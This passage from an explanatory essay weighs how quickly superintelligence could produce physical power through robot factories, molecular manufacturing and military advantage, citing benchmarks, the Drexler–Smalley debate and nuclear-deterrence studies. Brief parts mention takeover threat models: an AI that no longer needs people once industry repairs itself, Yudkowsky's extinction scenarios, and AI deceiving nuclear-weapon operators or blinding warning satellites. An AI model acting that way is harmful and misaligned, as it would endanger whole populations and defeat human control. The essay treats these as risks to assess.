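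Finer handwork is much less reliable. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that the previous version of the model unscrewed a light bulb in 92% of attempts but installed one in only 36%. Google DeepMind reports that the new version's success rates are 30 to 100% higher than its earlier baseline, depending on the type of task. Even if the 36% rate doubled, the robot would still fail to install the bulb in more than a quarter of attempts.

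General-purpose language models can now control robots too, by writing and running code. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested several of them on a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model practised every task five times, then attempted it in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts, keeping only its notes and code from practice. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43.

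Results varied widely between tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra never failed at fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor, adding numbers on an abacus or playing a melody on a toy piano. But across all the models, only five of 90 attempts ended with a dish in the dishwasher, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine. Cloth is hard to predict because it changes shape when a hand touches it.

Real robots are harder to control than simulated ones, but models are quickly getting better at it. The robotics company XDOF tests models on 16 tasks with a two-armed robot and repeats each task 30 times. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2% of the attempts, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It was also the first model to tie a knot in a rope and to spread out a T-shirt, which models had failed to do in 143 earlier attempts.

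Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many such tests into one index. For two years, the odds of the leading system outscoring a fixed rival from 2024 doubled about every five months. Since September they have doubled about every five weeks. But the best language model still completes only one in ten of the hardest tasks in one test with real robots. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs $115 in computing. A person paid $30 an hour would cost $15 for the same half hour and would usually finish sooner.

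Playground projects that if the pace since September continues for another year, the best system will finish nine in ten of those tasks, each in about three minutes and for $12. At the slower pace of the previous two years, it would finish about a quarter. Three months of data is too little to tell which projection is better, particularly since most of the gain came from two models released eight days apart.

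All of these tests use short tasks that people have prepared. They do not measure whether a robot can work for months without breaking down, repair another robot or install a furnace on a muddy building site. They also leave out most of the loop in which robots build more robots. *Inside The European Factory Where Robots Are Building Robots* (Koetsier, 2026) describes a plant where the company Agile Robots uses robots to help make robots. To close the loop, robots would also have to produce the gears, motors and chips, and the machines that make those.

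### Gears, building sites and power

Denain and Rivière ask how quickly production could rise if robots suddenly became useful for most manual work. They leave out both robots that build robots and superintelligent managers, so their estimates describe the human-run growth that would have to come first. They suppose that demand surges at the end of 2027, and estimate yearly production three years later:

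| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Achievable rate, end of 2030 | Higher but plausible rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 1.5 to 3 million | 5 to 10 million |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 2 to 5 million | 8 to 15 million |
| Drones | 16 million | 100 to 200 million | 300 to 500 million |

The scarcest parts are *reducers*, precision gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one. A simple humanoid needs six of one common type, and the world makes about 3 million of those a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if all of them went to humanoids. Robots with very dexterous hands could need three times as many or more. Manufacturers can expand production because reducers, unlike chips, do not need clean rooms. Denain and Rivière think a 10- to 30-fold increase by 2030 is plausible if demand is strong.

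New factories also take time. In China, a car or robot plant can open in 6 to 9 months at best, while most Western countries need two years or more. Converting an existing American car plant takes 6 to 10 months. In the simplified calculation above, an automated economy would grow 8-fold in six years with a two-year delay, and about 18-fold with a nine-month delay.

Denain and Rivière's lower estimate for humanoids in 2030 implies a doubling about every eight months from 2025. American fighter-plane production grew equally fast in the Second World War, by a factor of 2.8 a year. Both are faster than Binder's yearly doubling, and neither requires robots that copy themselves. A single product can grow that quickly because its makers take workers, steel and buildings from the rest of the economy, which isn't possible when the whole economy has to double.

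This is why Binder expects a slow start. If suitable AI arrived today, investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, and prices of physical goods would rise at first. Electricity generation, already a large industry with expensive equipment, would need about four years to double and another two to double again. Binder still projects tens of millions of robots a year within a few years, counting humanoids, excavators, mobile arms and other types.

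In the long run, energy production has a lot of room to grow. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that people produce energy equal to about 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches Earth, and that solar panels on less than 2% of the oceans or deserts could supply 100 times what people produce now. But an economy whose energy use doubled every year would need that much within seven years. Heat would eventually become a problem too. If fusion plants produced half as much power as the sunlight falling on Earth, the planet would warm by tens of degrees. Energy use would reach that level after 12 more doublings.

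### Mines, permits and the last few tasks

Proponents also expect there to be enough raw material. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that people have used only a tiny fraction of the accessible iron, copper and aluminium. Binder adds that mining is only about 1% of output, so even a large rise in its cost would hardly slow growth. Oil is the exception, because cheap reserves would run out once the economy had grown severalfold. An economy that stopped burning fossil fuels could still double, though in closer to two years than one.

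These answers address how much ore is in the ground better than how fast it can be mined. A new copper mine often takes more than a decade to go from discovery to production. Robots could dig faster, but surveys, permits and negotiations with local residents take up much of that time.

Binder accepts that regulation will slow the build-out but doubts that it can prevent it. If one US state bans the robots, the factories move to another, and if the United States gives them up, China gains a much larger industrial base. The argument is persuasive for factories, which can go almost anywhere, but less so for mines and power lines, which a few determined landowners can block for years. MacAskill and Moorhouse think authoritarian states could grow faster because they can force a higher rate of saving and ignore environmental rules. Local opposition may therefore do more to shift industrial growth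 elsewhere than to prevent it.

Some work may also be hard to automate. If people still had to do one task in 20, Binder argues, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, because everyone robots had replaced could move to that task. By then AI would probably have learned to do it. This argument assumes that anyone can learn the remaining task. If it takes ten years of training, as some surgery and engineering does, the shortage would begin much sooner.

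Many economists expect far slower growth. Even in Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti's fastest scenario, the economy grows 13% a year by 2040, a rate that takes almost six years to double output. Part of the gap arises because economic output includes haircuts, schooling and legal advice at their market prices, while Binder counts physical goods and ignores how much people value them. The economists' measure predicts living standards better, but the number of machines a country can build matters more for how much harm it could do.

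### Dangers that do not wait for factories

Some dangers that faster research could bring would require more new industry than others. Building a thousand times as many nuclear warheads as exist today would take a far larger industrial base, as would building enough robots to replace human soldiers. An AI could do without people altogether only if industry ran and repaired itself, because the AI's computers depend on power stations and chip plants.

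Attacks on software or encryption need only computers. An engineered disease would need no industrial explosion either, since a pathogen reproduces on its own as it spreads. Small drones are an intermediate case. MacAskill and Moorhouse think someone could build a very large number of insect-sized drones quickly and secretly, because each uses so little material.

Large projects also give other people more warning. By Denain and Rivière's figures, producing 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, some 40,000 construction workers and 20 times the world's current output of the scarcest gears. Foreign governments could see the plants in satellite images and the orders in trade statistics, whereas a breakthrough in biology or code-breaking might leave no such trace.

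Slow production can therefore hurt defenders more than attackers. An attacker may need only one working method, while protection against a new disease could require masks for billions of people and germ-killing ultraviolet lamps in most public buildings. If research speeds up years before industry does, AI could design this equipment in a week, but factories would still need years to make it. This strengthens the case for stockpiling protective equipment as soon as possible, as MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend.

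## Machines built atom by atom

Davidson and Hadshar describe an industrial explosion in whose last phase machines would assemble products atom by atom. Nobody has built a factory that works this way, and almost everything known about it comes from calculation, so it is a good test of whether thinking can get far ahead of experiment. If a superintelligence could design such a factory from known physics and get it working after a few trials, it could avoid much of the waiting that slows biology and industry.

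### What Drexler calculated

The American engineer K. Eric Drexler made the idea famous in *Engines of Creation* (1986), which described hypothetical "assemblers", tiny mobile machines that could build almost anything. His technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) proposes something narrower, a desktop factory whose machinery would bring reactive molecules together at exactly chosen positions. He calls this *molecular manufacturing* or atomically precise manufacturing. In ordinary chemistry, by contrast, molecules meet by drifting about in a liquid or gas, and the chemist picks conditions that favor the right product.

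He expects such a factory to be fast because small machines have less distance to cover. An arm a million times shorter, with its tip moving at the same speed, finishes each stroke in a millionth of the time. Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, lists what *Nanosystems* claims to be physically possible, including:

- more than a million operations per second by each device
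- assembly of a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds, or less than three hours
- production systems that double their own capacity in under 10,000 seconds

The second claim depends on the third. A kilogram of water contains about 10^26 atoms. One device placing a million atoms a second would need 10^20 seconds to place that many, over 200 times the age of the universe. Finishing in 10,000 seconds would require 10^16 devices, far too many to build unless the devices build one another. If their number doubled every 10,000 seconds, one device would become that many after 53 doublings, or about six days. Binder's robot factories would need about a year to double once.

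Laboratories are a very long way from building machines atom by atom. Researchers at IBM spelled out the company's initials with individual atoms in 1990, and others have since pushed atoms and molecules around on surfaces. But Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, told the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal that, as of 2023, nobody had assembled even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure this way (*"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, 2023).

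### Fingers, water and a short list of reactions

Drexler's best-known critic was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. In a 2001 article for Scientific American, he argued that an assembler would have to control every atom around the site of a reaction. That would take many "fingers", and since the fingers are also made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit. They would also be too sticky, because the assembler could not release an atom on command once it had bonded to a finger.

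Drexler answered in a 2003 open letter, which Chemical & Engineering News printed with three further letters between him and Smalley in Baum (2003), *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. Drexler wrote that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would position whole molecules, whose atoms stay in place because they are bonded to their neighbours. Enzymes and ribosomes, the molecular machines that carry out and direct chemistry in living cells, also do precise work without fingers.

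Smalley replied that an assembler using something like enzymes would need water and could then make only what is stable in water, which would rule out steel, silicon crystals and most other materials of modern technology. Drexler said that his factory would contain no enzymes. It would use computers, conveyors and positioning devices, and would prevent unwanted reactions by keeping the wrong molecules apart.

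Drexler had the stronger argument up to this point. The fingers were not part of his proposal, and Smalley overstated the need for water. Chemists had been using some enzymes in nearly dry organic solvents since the 1980s, and industry makes metals and semiconductors without enzymes. According to the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler wrote in 2004 that he knew of no scientist who endorsed the water argument. The institute is not a neutral source, because Drexler co-founded it.

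Smalley made a better objection in his last letter. He agreed that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but thought it would usually be the wrong one. Drexler had said that designers could then choose other conditions or another product. Smalley replied that he had seen no convincing argument that the reliable reactions would make up more than "a very, very short list". Only experiments, or calculations much better than those of 2003, could show how long the list is.

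### What the National Research Council concluded

On 3 December 2003, two days after the exchange appeared in print, President George W. Bush signed an act of Congress calling for a study of whether molecular self-assembly could be used for manufacturing. In self-assembly, molecules arrange themselves without machinery to position them, as water molecules do in a snowflake. In *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), the National Research Council found the method feasible for making materials and simple devices such as medical sensors. Its committee also took up a harder question, which Congress had not asked, about the kind of factories Drexler had in mind.

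The committee concluded that what engineers could eventually attain "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". It wrote that Drexler's arguments use accepted science, and Open Philanthropy notes that the committee identified no specific technical flaws in them. But too few of the key ideas had been demonstrated in a laboratory, and to make large objects, the machinery would need a very low error rate, very high speed and almost perfect energy efficiency. The committee also noted that a calculation can show that a structure would be stable without showing how to build it.

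Suppose each placement goes wrong once in a million times and nothing corrects the mistakes. A part that needs a million placements would then come out perfect 37% of the time, and one that needs ten million about once in 22,000 attempts. Drexler proposes redundancy, so that a product still works when some of its parts are faulty. Computers and living cells tolerate faults this way, but the amount of redundancy a molecular factory needs depends on its error rate, which nobody has measured.

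The committee compared Drexler's work to two earlier pieces of visionary engineering. One was the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 argument that rockets could reach space, which the first one did 41 years later. The other was the space elevator, a cable from the ground into orbit, which nobody has built. Altman mentioned space elevators alongside nanorobots on the a16z podcast in December 2026. According to 凤凰网's transcript, he gave them as examples of things that might suddenly become feasible with the next generation of models, given enormous computing power and data to learn from, but he did not argue that either would.

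Tsiolkovsky could be right so early because his argument needed little more than one equation:

final speed = exhaust speed × ln(full mass ÷ empty mass)

A rocket needs to gain about 9.4 kilometres per second to reach orbit, including losses. Burning hydrogen with oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.5 kilometres per second, so the rocket must weigh about eight times as much full as empty, which is difficult but possible. Black powder gives roughly 1 kilometre per second, which raises the ratio to a hopeless 12,000 or so. An equally simple calculation shows how strong a space elevator's cable must be, but not how to make one. Drexler's factory looks more like the elevator, because its success depends on many manufacturing details.

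### Why forecasters of superintelligence care

Molecular manufacturing would remove several of the limits that earlier forecasts rely on. A factory that could copy itself in hours would not take years to build or require giant plants that satellites could photograph. Some forecasters expect this technology soon after AI takes over AI research. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, predicting that a population of superhuman AI agents would probably develop technologies such as molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. Molecular manufacturing is also part of Yudkowsky's scenarios of human extinction.

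Epoch AI accepts that AI systems could improve very quickly, but finds that almost nobody has worked out how hard it would be for them to develop such technologies. It proposes picking one technology, assuming a specific number of AI workers with specific abilities, and estimating how long they would take to develop it. It knows of only one public attempt, Binder's work on energy production. Predictions about molecular manufacturing therefore rest mostly on a general argument about how much thinking can replace experiments.

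### The case for few experiments

Yudkowsky (2008) made that argument in a short story, *That Alien Message*. In a world where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to flicker in a pattern that encodes a picture, sent at one bit per second. The picture takes a month and a half to arrive, and the next one comes ten years later. Scientists spend the decades between pictures working out the physics of the senders' universe. The senders live far more slowly, so they think only moments have passed and never suspect that anyone could learn this much from so little data.

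Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used data very inefficiently. He writes that an ideal reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. He accepts that data can reveal only so much, since each new bit can be expected to rule out no more than half of the remaining possibilities. But a few webcam frames contain millions of bits, so that limit is extremely high.

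The apple is a poor example, however, because hardly any of those bits concern relativity. For an apple near the ground, Einstein's theory changes Newton's prediction by roughly one part in a billion. At 30 frames per second, the apple falls about two centimetres between the first frame and the third, so the theories differ by less than the width of an atom, which no webcam could record. titotal has also argued that three frames are far too few to deduce the law. A powerful mind might still think of general relativity, since that takes only mathematics, but it couldn't tell from the video that the theory was true.

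Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the argument more carefully in the online supplement to their 2025 book on superintelligence. One part, *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025), concedes that minds thinking a thousand times faster would not necessarily produce technology a thousand times faster. It then lists ways a clever reasoner can use more thought to save time on testing, such as finding the answer in old data, replacing a slow test with a faster one, running many rough tests at once, or building a device that works whichever of several guesses is right.

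Each of these works in some cases. Einstein's theory explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit years before the 1919 eclipse confirmed it, so a good reasoner did not have to wait for the eclipse. Engineers built an early navigation satellite to run with or without Einstein's correction to its clock. But covering every possibility quickly becomes impractical, because 20 independent yes-or-no uncertainties produce more than a million combinations. The Mercury data existed only because astronomers had spent generations collecting it, and nobody has collected comparable data on how molecular factories behave.

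Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that such machines are possible. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, another part of the supplement, points out that algae are already microscopic solar-powered factories that copy themselves in less than a day. Human engineers may be able to do better, because evolution can only make small changes that are each immediately useful. For example, the nerve from a giraffe's brain to its throat runs down the neck, loops round an artery near the heart and comes back up, a detour of several metres that any engineer would remove.

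This is convincing evidence that self-copying molecular machines can exist and that evolution has missed good designs, but it does not show that Drexler's design is one of them. In comments under his article, titotal gave a more than 95% chance that something self-copying and more impressive than bacteria is possible, but he was far more doubtful about the version Drexler's followers had tried to build.

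### Where calculation becomes too expensive

The physics an AI would need is already known. In 1926, Erwin Schrödinger published the equation that governs electrons in molecules, and almost all of chemistry follows from it. But, as titotal stresses, nobody can solve it exactly for anything large.

Electrons affect one another, so a full description of a molecule needs a number for every combination of their positions. If a computer allows ten possible values for each of an electron's three coordinates, one electron has 1,000 possible positions, two have a million combinations, and N have 10^(3N). A water molecule has ten electrons, so describing it takes 10^30 numbers. With 27 electrons, the description would need more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe.

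Chemists therefore use approximations. Density functional theory, the most common, replaces the full description with the average density of electrons. Coupled-cluster methods are usually more accurate and far more expensive. The table shows roughly how the standard versions scale:

| Method | Cost of doubling the number of electrons | What a million times more computing power buys |
|---|---|---|
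| Density functional theory (cost grows as N³) | 8 times | 100 times as many electrons |
| Accurate coupled cluster (N⁷) | 128 times | 7 times as many electrons |
| Full description on the grid above (10^(3N)) | 10^30 times, from 10 to 20 electrons | 2 more electrons |

Even a civilisation of superintelligences could not use these methods to simulate a whole factory, which would contain billions of atoms or more. But there are good reasons to expect better methods. Electrons respond mostly to their near neighbours, and for many materials programmers have used this to make computing time grow only in proportion to the number of atoms. Machine learning can also imitate slow calculations. In May 2025 Meta, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and other partners released Open Molecules 2025, a collection of more than 100 million density-functional calculations that took about six billion processor-hours.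 Models trained on such data can give similar answers about 10,000 times faster, though they reproduce the errors of the approximation used to generate the data.

AlphaFold is the most encouraging precedent. Trying every possible shape of a protein would take longer than the age of the universe, but AlphaFold avoids this search by using patterns it learned from past experiments.

A scientist studying a particular material has to predict whatever it does, but a designer can reject any part whose behaviour is hard to predict. Engineers built safe bridges long before anyone could simulate steel, by making them much stronger than their rough calculations required. Drexler's method is similar, and it considerably weakens the argument from intractability. However, it works only if the approximations are good enough to show which parts are safe choices.

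An example in titotal's article suggests that simulations were not good enough in the 2000s. Theorists simulated one of the simplest steps in molecular manufacturing, in which a tool puts down two atoms and withdraws. In their first simulations, the better of two tools failed four times out of five. A later paper called that analysis too simple and reported that the same tool succeeded every time. titotal found the second result surprising but could not say which was right, and no experiment had settled the question.

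### Ten months in Nottingham

The simulations came from a collaboration that the theorists Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle started in the early 2000s to build a molecular factory. It expected to finish the first three of its four stages by 2023 and to sell factories by 2030. As far as titotal could tell, every publication it listed was theoretical or computational. Rintamaki, in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, is more sympathetic to Drexler but similarly complains that only a handful of relevant experiments have appeared, though the mathematics works well enough to be interesting.

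Moriarty led the only experimental team. He had joined after publicly criticising the plan, and he began work in 2008. After ten months, the team had only a few blurred images of the surface where it was supposed to place atoms. Without clear images, it could not tell whether a placement had worked. It moved to an easier material and flipped a tiny mechanical switch there, but it never tested the step the theorists had spent years calculating.

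The collaboration was short of money, so its failure is little evidence about whether molecular factories are possible. It does show that a project can be stopped by problems that the calculations didn't cover. The theorists had studied whether the atoms would go where they should, but the team was stopped by the difficulty of preparing the surface and keeping the instrument's tip sharp. A superintelligence that had read every paper on the subject might have foreseen this, though it would have had more trouble foreseeing problems that no laboratory had yet run into.

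Enthusiasts have been much too optimistic before. In 1999, Yudkowsky guessed that molecular nanotechnology would arrive by 2010. In 2023, titotal guessed that it would take at least 60 more years at the current rate of research, if it happens at all.

### A million superintelligences

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* scenario, argued in the comments on titotal's article that the current rate of research is the wrong measure. He asked instead whether a million superintelligences could do it within a few years. He expected the limit to be either experiments or computing power, not a shortage of clever ideas. Because nobody knows how much of either the problem needs, he argued that estimates should range over many powers of ten. He guessed a 50% chance of some very powerful kind of molecular factory, but admitted that he had more or less made the number up.

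One can reach such a guess by assuming that the work still needed is between 1 and 10^12 times what people have done so far, with every power of ten equally likely. If superintelligences can do a million times as much work as people have done, they cover 6 of the 12 powers of ten and have a 50% chance of success. If the work consists of experiments and they can run only a hundred times as many, they cover 2 of the 12, and the chance is about 17%. The estimate therefore depends mostly on how much superintelligences can speed up experiments.

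titotal expected laboratory work to be the bottleneck, because technicians work at human speed and an automated laboratory to replace them would probably take more than a few years to build. Kokotajlo thought one or two years might be enough, with people following the AIs' instructions in the meantime.

Kokotajlo's view is more plausible here than it would be in medicine. Cells need days to grow and patients need months to recover, but two molecules react in far less than a second. Moriarty's laboratory spent most of its time preparing samples and repairing tips, and he has suggested that machine learning could automate some of that work. A thousand instruments running day and night might gather as much data in a year as one team could in several thousand years. The steps would still have to happen in order, because nobody can test the second stage of a factory before the first one works.

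Faster experiments would also leave less warning of a sudden advance. The specialists whom Open Philanthropy interviewed around 2015 thought that anyone who followed the field closely was extremely unlikely to be surprised by one, unless the work was secret. They were thinking of research at a human pace. At a hundred times that pace, an observer would have about five weeks to notice ten years of visible progress.

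## Weapons and the balance of military power

In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence will let some countries' militaries improve much faster than others, although governments plan their defences on the assumption that rivals improve at roughly the same pace. In one of the essays, "The Free World Must Prevail", he expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that pace, a country two or three years ahead in AI would be 20 or 30 years ahead in weapons research. He uses two historical episodes to show how much of a military advantage such a lead could give.

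### Tokyo, Hiroshima and the hydrogen bomb

In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner likens human-level AI to the atomic bomb and superintelligence to the hydrogen bomb. In 1945 hundreds of American bombers dropped thousands of tons of bombs on Tokyo, and later that year one atomic bomb did similar damage to Hiroshima. He sees the atomic bomb as a more efficient way to do something familiar. Seven years later, the hydrogen bomb multiplied that explosive power a thousandfold. A single hydrogen bomb had more explosive power than all the bombs dropped in the Second World War combined, and could annihilate a country.

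The figures are roughly right. In the worst raid on Tokyo, 279 bombers dropped about 1,700 tons of incendiaries and killed around 100,000 people. The Hiroshima bomb, equal to about 15,000 tons of TNT, killed a similar number but burned less than a third as much ground. The first hydrogen device, tested in 1952, was about 700 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, but it weighed more than 70 tonnes and no aircraft could carry it. The thousandfold figure matches a 1954 test, which was about a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The damage grew less than the energy, because the area a blast destroys rises roughly with the two-thirds power of its energy. A thousand times the energy therefore flattens about a hundred times the area.

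The comparison leaves out how little dominance these jumps produced. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years. It still could not stop the Soviet Union from taking control of eastern Europe or blockading West Berlin, partly because it had only about 50 bombs in 1948 and partly because its leaders did not want another war. The Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb in 1949 and a full hydrogen bomb in 1955.

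The jumps in explosive power did not continue. The largest bomb in history exploded in 1961, and the world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. Later research made nuclear weapons more accurate rather than another thousand times more powerful, because no armed force had a use for that much power. A compressed century might or might not produce another invention as important as the hydrogen bomb.

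### A hundred hours in 1991

Aschenbrenner's other example is the Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and months to dig in, but it lost the ground war in 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes this to the coalition's lead of 20 to 30 years in guided weapons, sensors, stealth aircraft and tank sights.

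The hundred hours cover only the ground war, which followed a six-week air campaign that, according to Malkasian (2021), wrecked Saddam Hussein's army and defences. A survey the US Air Force commissioned afterwards put only about 336,000 Iraqi soldiers in the area when the bombing began, roughly half the coalition's strength, whereas Aschenbrenner writes that the coalition barely matched the Iraqis in numbers. Nearly half of the 292 coalition deaths came from accidents and other non-combat causes, and estimates of Iraqi deaths range from a few thousand to about 100,000. The result was as lopsided as Aschenbrenner says, but technology explains less of it than he suggests.

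Training explains some of the rest. The military-affairs site War on the Rocks says the Iraqi army fell well short of the one the coalition had expected. In *Victory Misunderstood* (1996), the political scientist Stephen Biddle looked at coalition units without the newest equipment and found that US Marines in tanks of 1960s design also won with very few losses. He concluded that advanced weapons made Iraqi mistakes very costly, and that a more skilful enemy would have made fewer mistakes for the coalition to exploit.

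The American lead had also taken decades to build. American Heritage traces guided bombs to 1943, when German aircraft used them against Allied ships at Salerno, and reports that nearly every new American system was extremely controversial before the Gulf War. Even in 1991, less than a tenth of the bombs the coalition dropped were guided.

Other countries studied the Gulf War and have narrowed the gap, according to The National Interest's *The War America's Enemies Study That Changed Everything*. General Mark Kelly, then head of the US Air Force's Air Combat Command, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a war against a major power was unlikely to go as smoothly. A lead in weapons also helps less when the goal is to control a country. The United States had far better weapons than North Vietnam and the Taliban, and both outlasted it. The Gulf War is good evidence that a lead of two or three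 decades can destroy a badly trained army in open desert, but weaker evidence about anything more ambitious.

### A decisive lead

Aschenbrenner has in mind a larger military advantage than the one the United States had over Iraq in 1991. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* uses the term *decisive strategic advantage* for a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all the others. The United States had no such lead then, since it could not have defeated the Soviet Union the way it defeated Iraq. People who expect AI to provide one usually describe a new kind of weapon, a way round nuclear deterrence, or sheer industrial output.

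Jim Mitre of RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, described the new weapon to a US Senate subcommittee. His testimony, Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, draws on a paper he wrote with his colleague Joel Predd. They did not estimate how likely human-level or superhuman AI was. They treated it as plausible and sorted its possible effects into five problems for which a government should plan:

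- a "wonder weapon" that suddenly gives its owner a large advantage
- a broad shift in what makes a country powerful
- non-experts who gain the ability to make dangerous weapons
- AI systems that act on the world stage independently
- instability while countries race to be first

Mitre's example of a wonder weapon is a cyberattack so thorough that the victim cannot retaliate with a cyberattack of its own. It is a plausible candidate because building software requires no new factories. But an attacker could not rehearse it on the enemy's real networks, and disabling computers does not by itself defeat an army that can fight without them.

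Mitre adds that adopting a technology well has historically mattered more than inventing it. Britain sent the first tanks into battle in 1916. In 1940 Germany defeated French and British armies that together had more tanks, largely because it massed its tanks, gave them radios and combined them with aircraft. Superintelligent advisers could suggest such tactics at once, but officers would have to accept the advice and soldiers would have to practise the tactics.

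Development takes time too. The Pentagon chose the design of the F-35 fighter in 2001, declared the first squadron ready for combat in 2015 and approved full-rate production in 2024. Governments can move much faster in an emergency, as when the Manhattan Project produced a usable bomb between 1942 and 1945. Even so, suppose a country has a two-year lead in AI and needs four years to develop and field a new weapon. Its rival will have equally good AI for the last two of those years and can use it to prepare a response. Aschenbrenner's argument works best if the weapon takes less time to field than the rival takes to catch up.

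### Finding the submarines

A country that can retaliate after a nuclear attack can deter a much stronger enemy. Nuclear powers therefore hide part of their arsenals in submarines or on mobile launchers. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would probably let its owner neutralise even these, with better sensors to find them, small drones to sabotage them and missile defences to stop any missiles that were still launched. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), is less certain. He suggests that AI might also deceive the people who operate nuclear weapons or blind the satellites that warn of a launch. He grants that all of this may be infeasible, but thinks the stakes are too high to rely on deterrence.

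Keir Lieber and Daryl Press raised a similar concern before the current AI boom, arguing in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that more accurate missiles and better sensors were already making nuclear forces easier to find and destroy. AI could strengthen that trend by searching far more satellite images and sonar recordings than human analysts can.

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani are more sceptical. In *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025), they expect nuclear deterrence to survive AI. One difficulty for an attacker is that almost complete success is not enough, because a single submarine can carry dozens of warheads. If a country has eight submarines at sea and the attacker's chance of finding each one is independent of the others, the odds are:

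| Chance of finding each submarine | Chance of finding all eight | Chance that at least one escapes |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 43% | 57% |
| 99% | 92% | 8% |
| 99.9% | 99.2% | 0.8% |

The submarines' chances of being found may not be independent, since a new kind of sensor that reveals one might reveal them all. The attacker would then have better odds than the table shows, but would be relying on a single method that nobody had tried in a war.

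Submarines are also hard to find because water blocks light and most radio waves within a short distance. Searchers rely mainly on sound, and a quiet submarine is hard to hear above the background noise. AI can pick out fainter signals, but it cannot recover a signal that no sensor recorded. On land, launchers can move after they are sighted. A long-range missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and by then a launcher driving at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 30 kilometres, an area of up to 2,800 square kilometres. Sceptics can point to the Gulf War, in which the coalition controlled the air and flew more than a thousand sorties against Iraq's mobile missile launchers, yet the Air Force's survey could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed a single one.

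Defenders also adapt to better sensors. During the Cold War, the US Navy tracked many Soviet submarines by their noise until spies told Moscow how well this worked, and Soviet shipyards built quieter submarines. An AI that can design better sensors can also design better decoys and quieter engines, but this helps only countries that have such an AI.

Missile defence would make the attacker's task easier because, as Forethought's MacAskill and Moorhouse point out, a country with a truly effective shield could strike first without having to destroy every enemy weapon. Suppose the victim has 1,000 warheads, the first strike destroys 90% of them and the shield stops 95% of the rest. Five still get through, and each could destroy much of a city. Aschenbrenner cites Israel and its allies, who in 2024 intercepted "99%" of 300 missiles from Iran. But more than half of the 300 were slow drones, and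 an interception rate of 99%, though excellent against conventional explosives, is inadequate against nuclear weapons.

The sceptics' arguments are strong if the attacker has only present-day sensors with better software, but weaker if it has a hundred years of new physics and engineering, which might produce a way of seeing through water that nobody has thought of. Still, the attacker's leaders would have to risk their own cities on a system they could never fully test, and even a small chance of failure might deter them.

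### Outproducing everyone else

Aschenbrenner also expects robot factories to supply the leading country with millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. Production volume has mattered in past wars. In 1944 the United States built about 96,000 military aircraft and Japan about 28,000, and better Japanese designs could hardly have made up for the difference.

The British engineer Frederick Lanchester gave a reason in 1916. If every unit in a battle can fire at any enemy unit, then:

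fighting strength = quality of each unit × (number of units)²

A larger force fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's shots over more targets, so under Lanchester's square law its strength grows with the square of its numbers. A force with three times as many drones can therefore match one whose drones are nine times as good. The law helps explain why manufacturing output matters, but it ignores terrain, surprise and supply, so it is not a forecast.

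If two countries' robot industries both double every year, the one that started two years earlier produces four times as much. That ratio stays the same as long as both keep doubling every year. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that if growth keeps accelerating, the same head start becomes a proportionally larger lead. But the follower may start with more factories. China accounts for nearly 30% of the world's manufacturing, about twice the American share, so an American head start of two years would give the United States twice China's output instead of four times.

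Producing more weapons would not by itself remove the other side's nuclear weapons, but it could make threats to use them less believable. Amodei doubts that a government would start a nuclear war to stop a swarm of drones, even if the drones might conquer its country. NATO faced a similar doubt in the Cold War, when it threatened to answer a Soviet tank invasion with nuclear weapons. That threat was never tested, so it does not show how a government would respond to drones.

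### Striking before it is too late

A country that expects to lose its deterrent has a reason to act while the deterrent still works. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe two versions of this danger. A leading power might attack before its rival completes a missile shield, or start a war because a rival is about to overtake it. Faster research would make both more likely by giving governments less time to negotiate.

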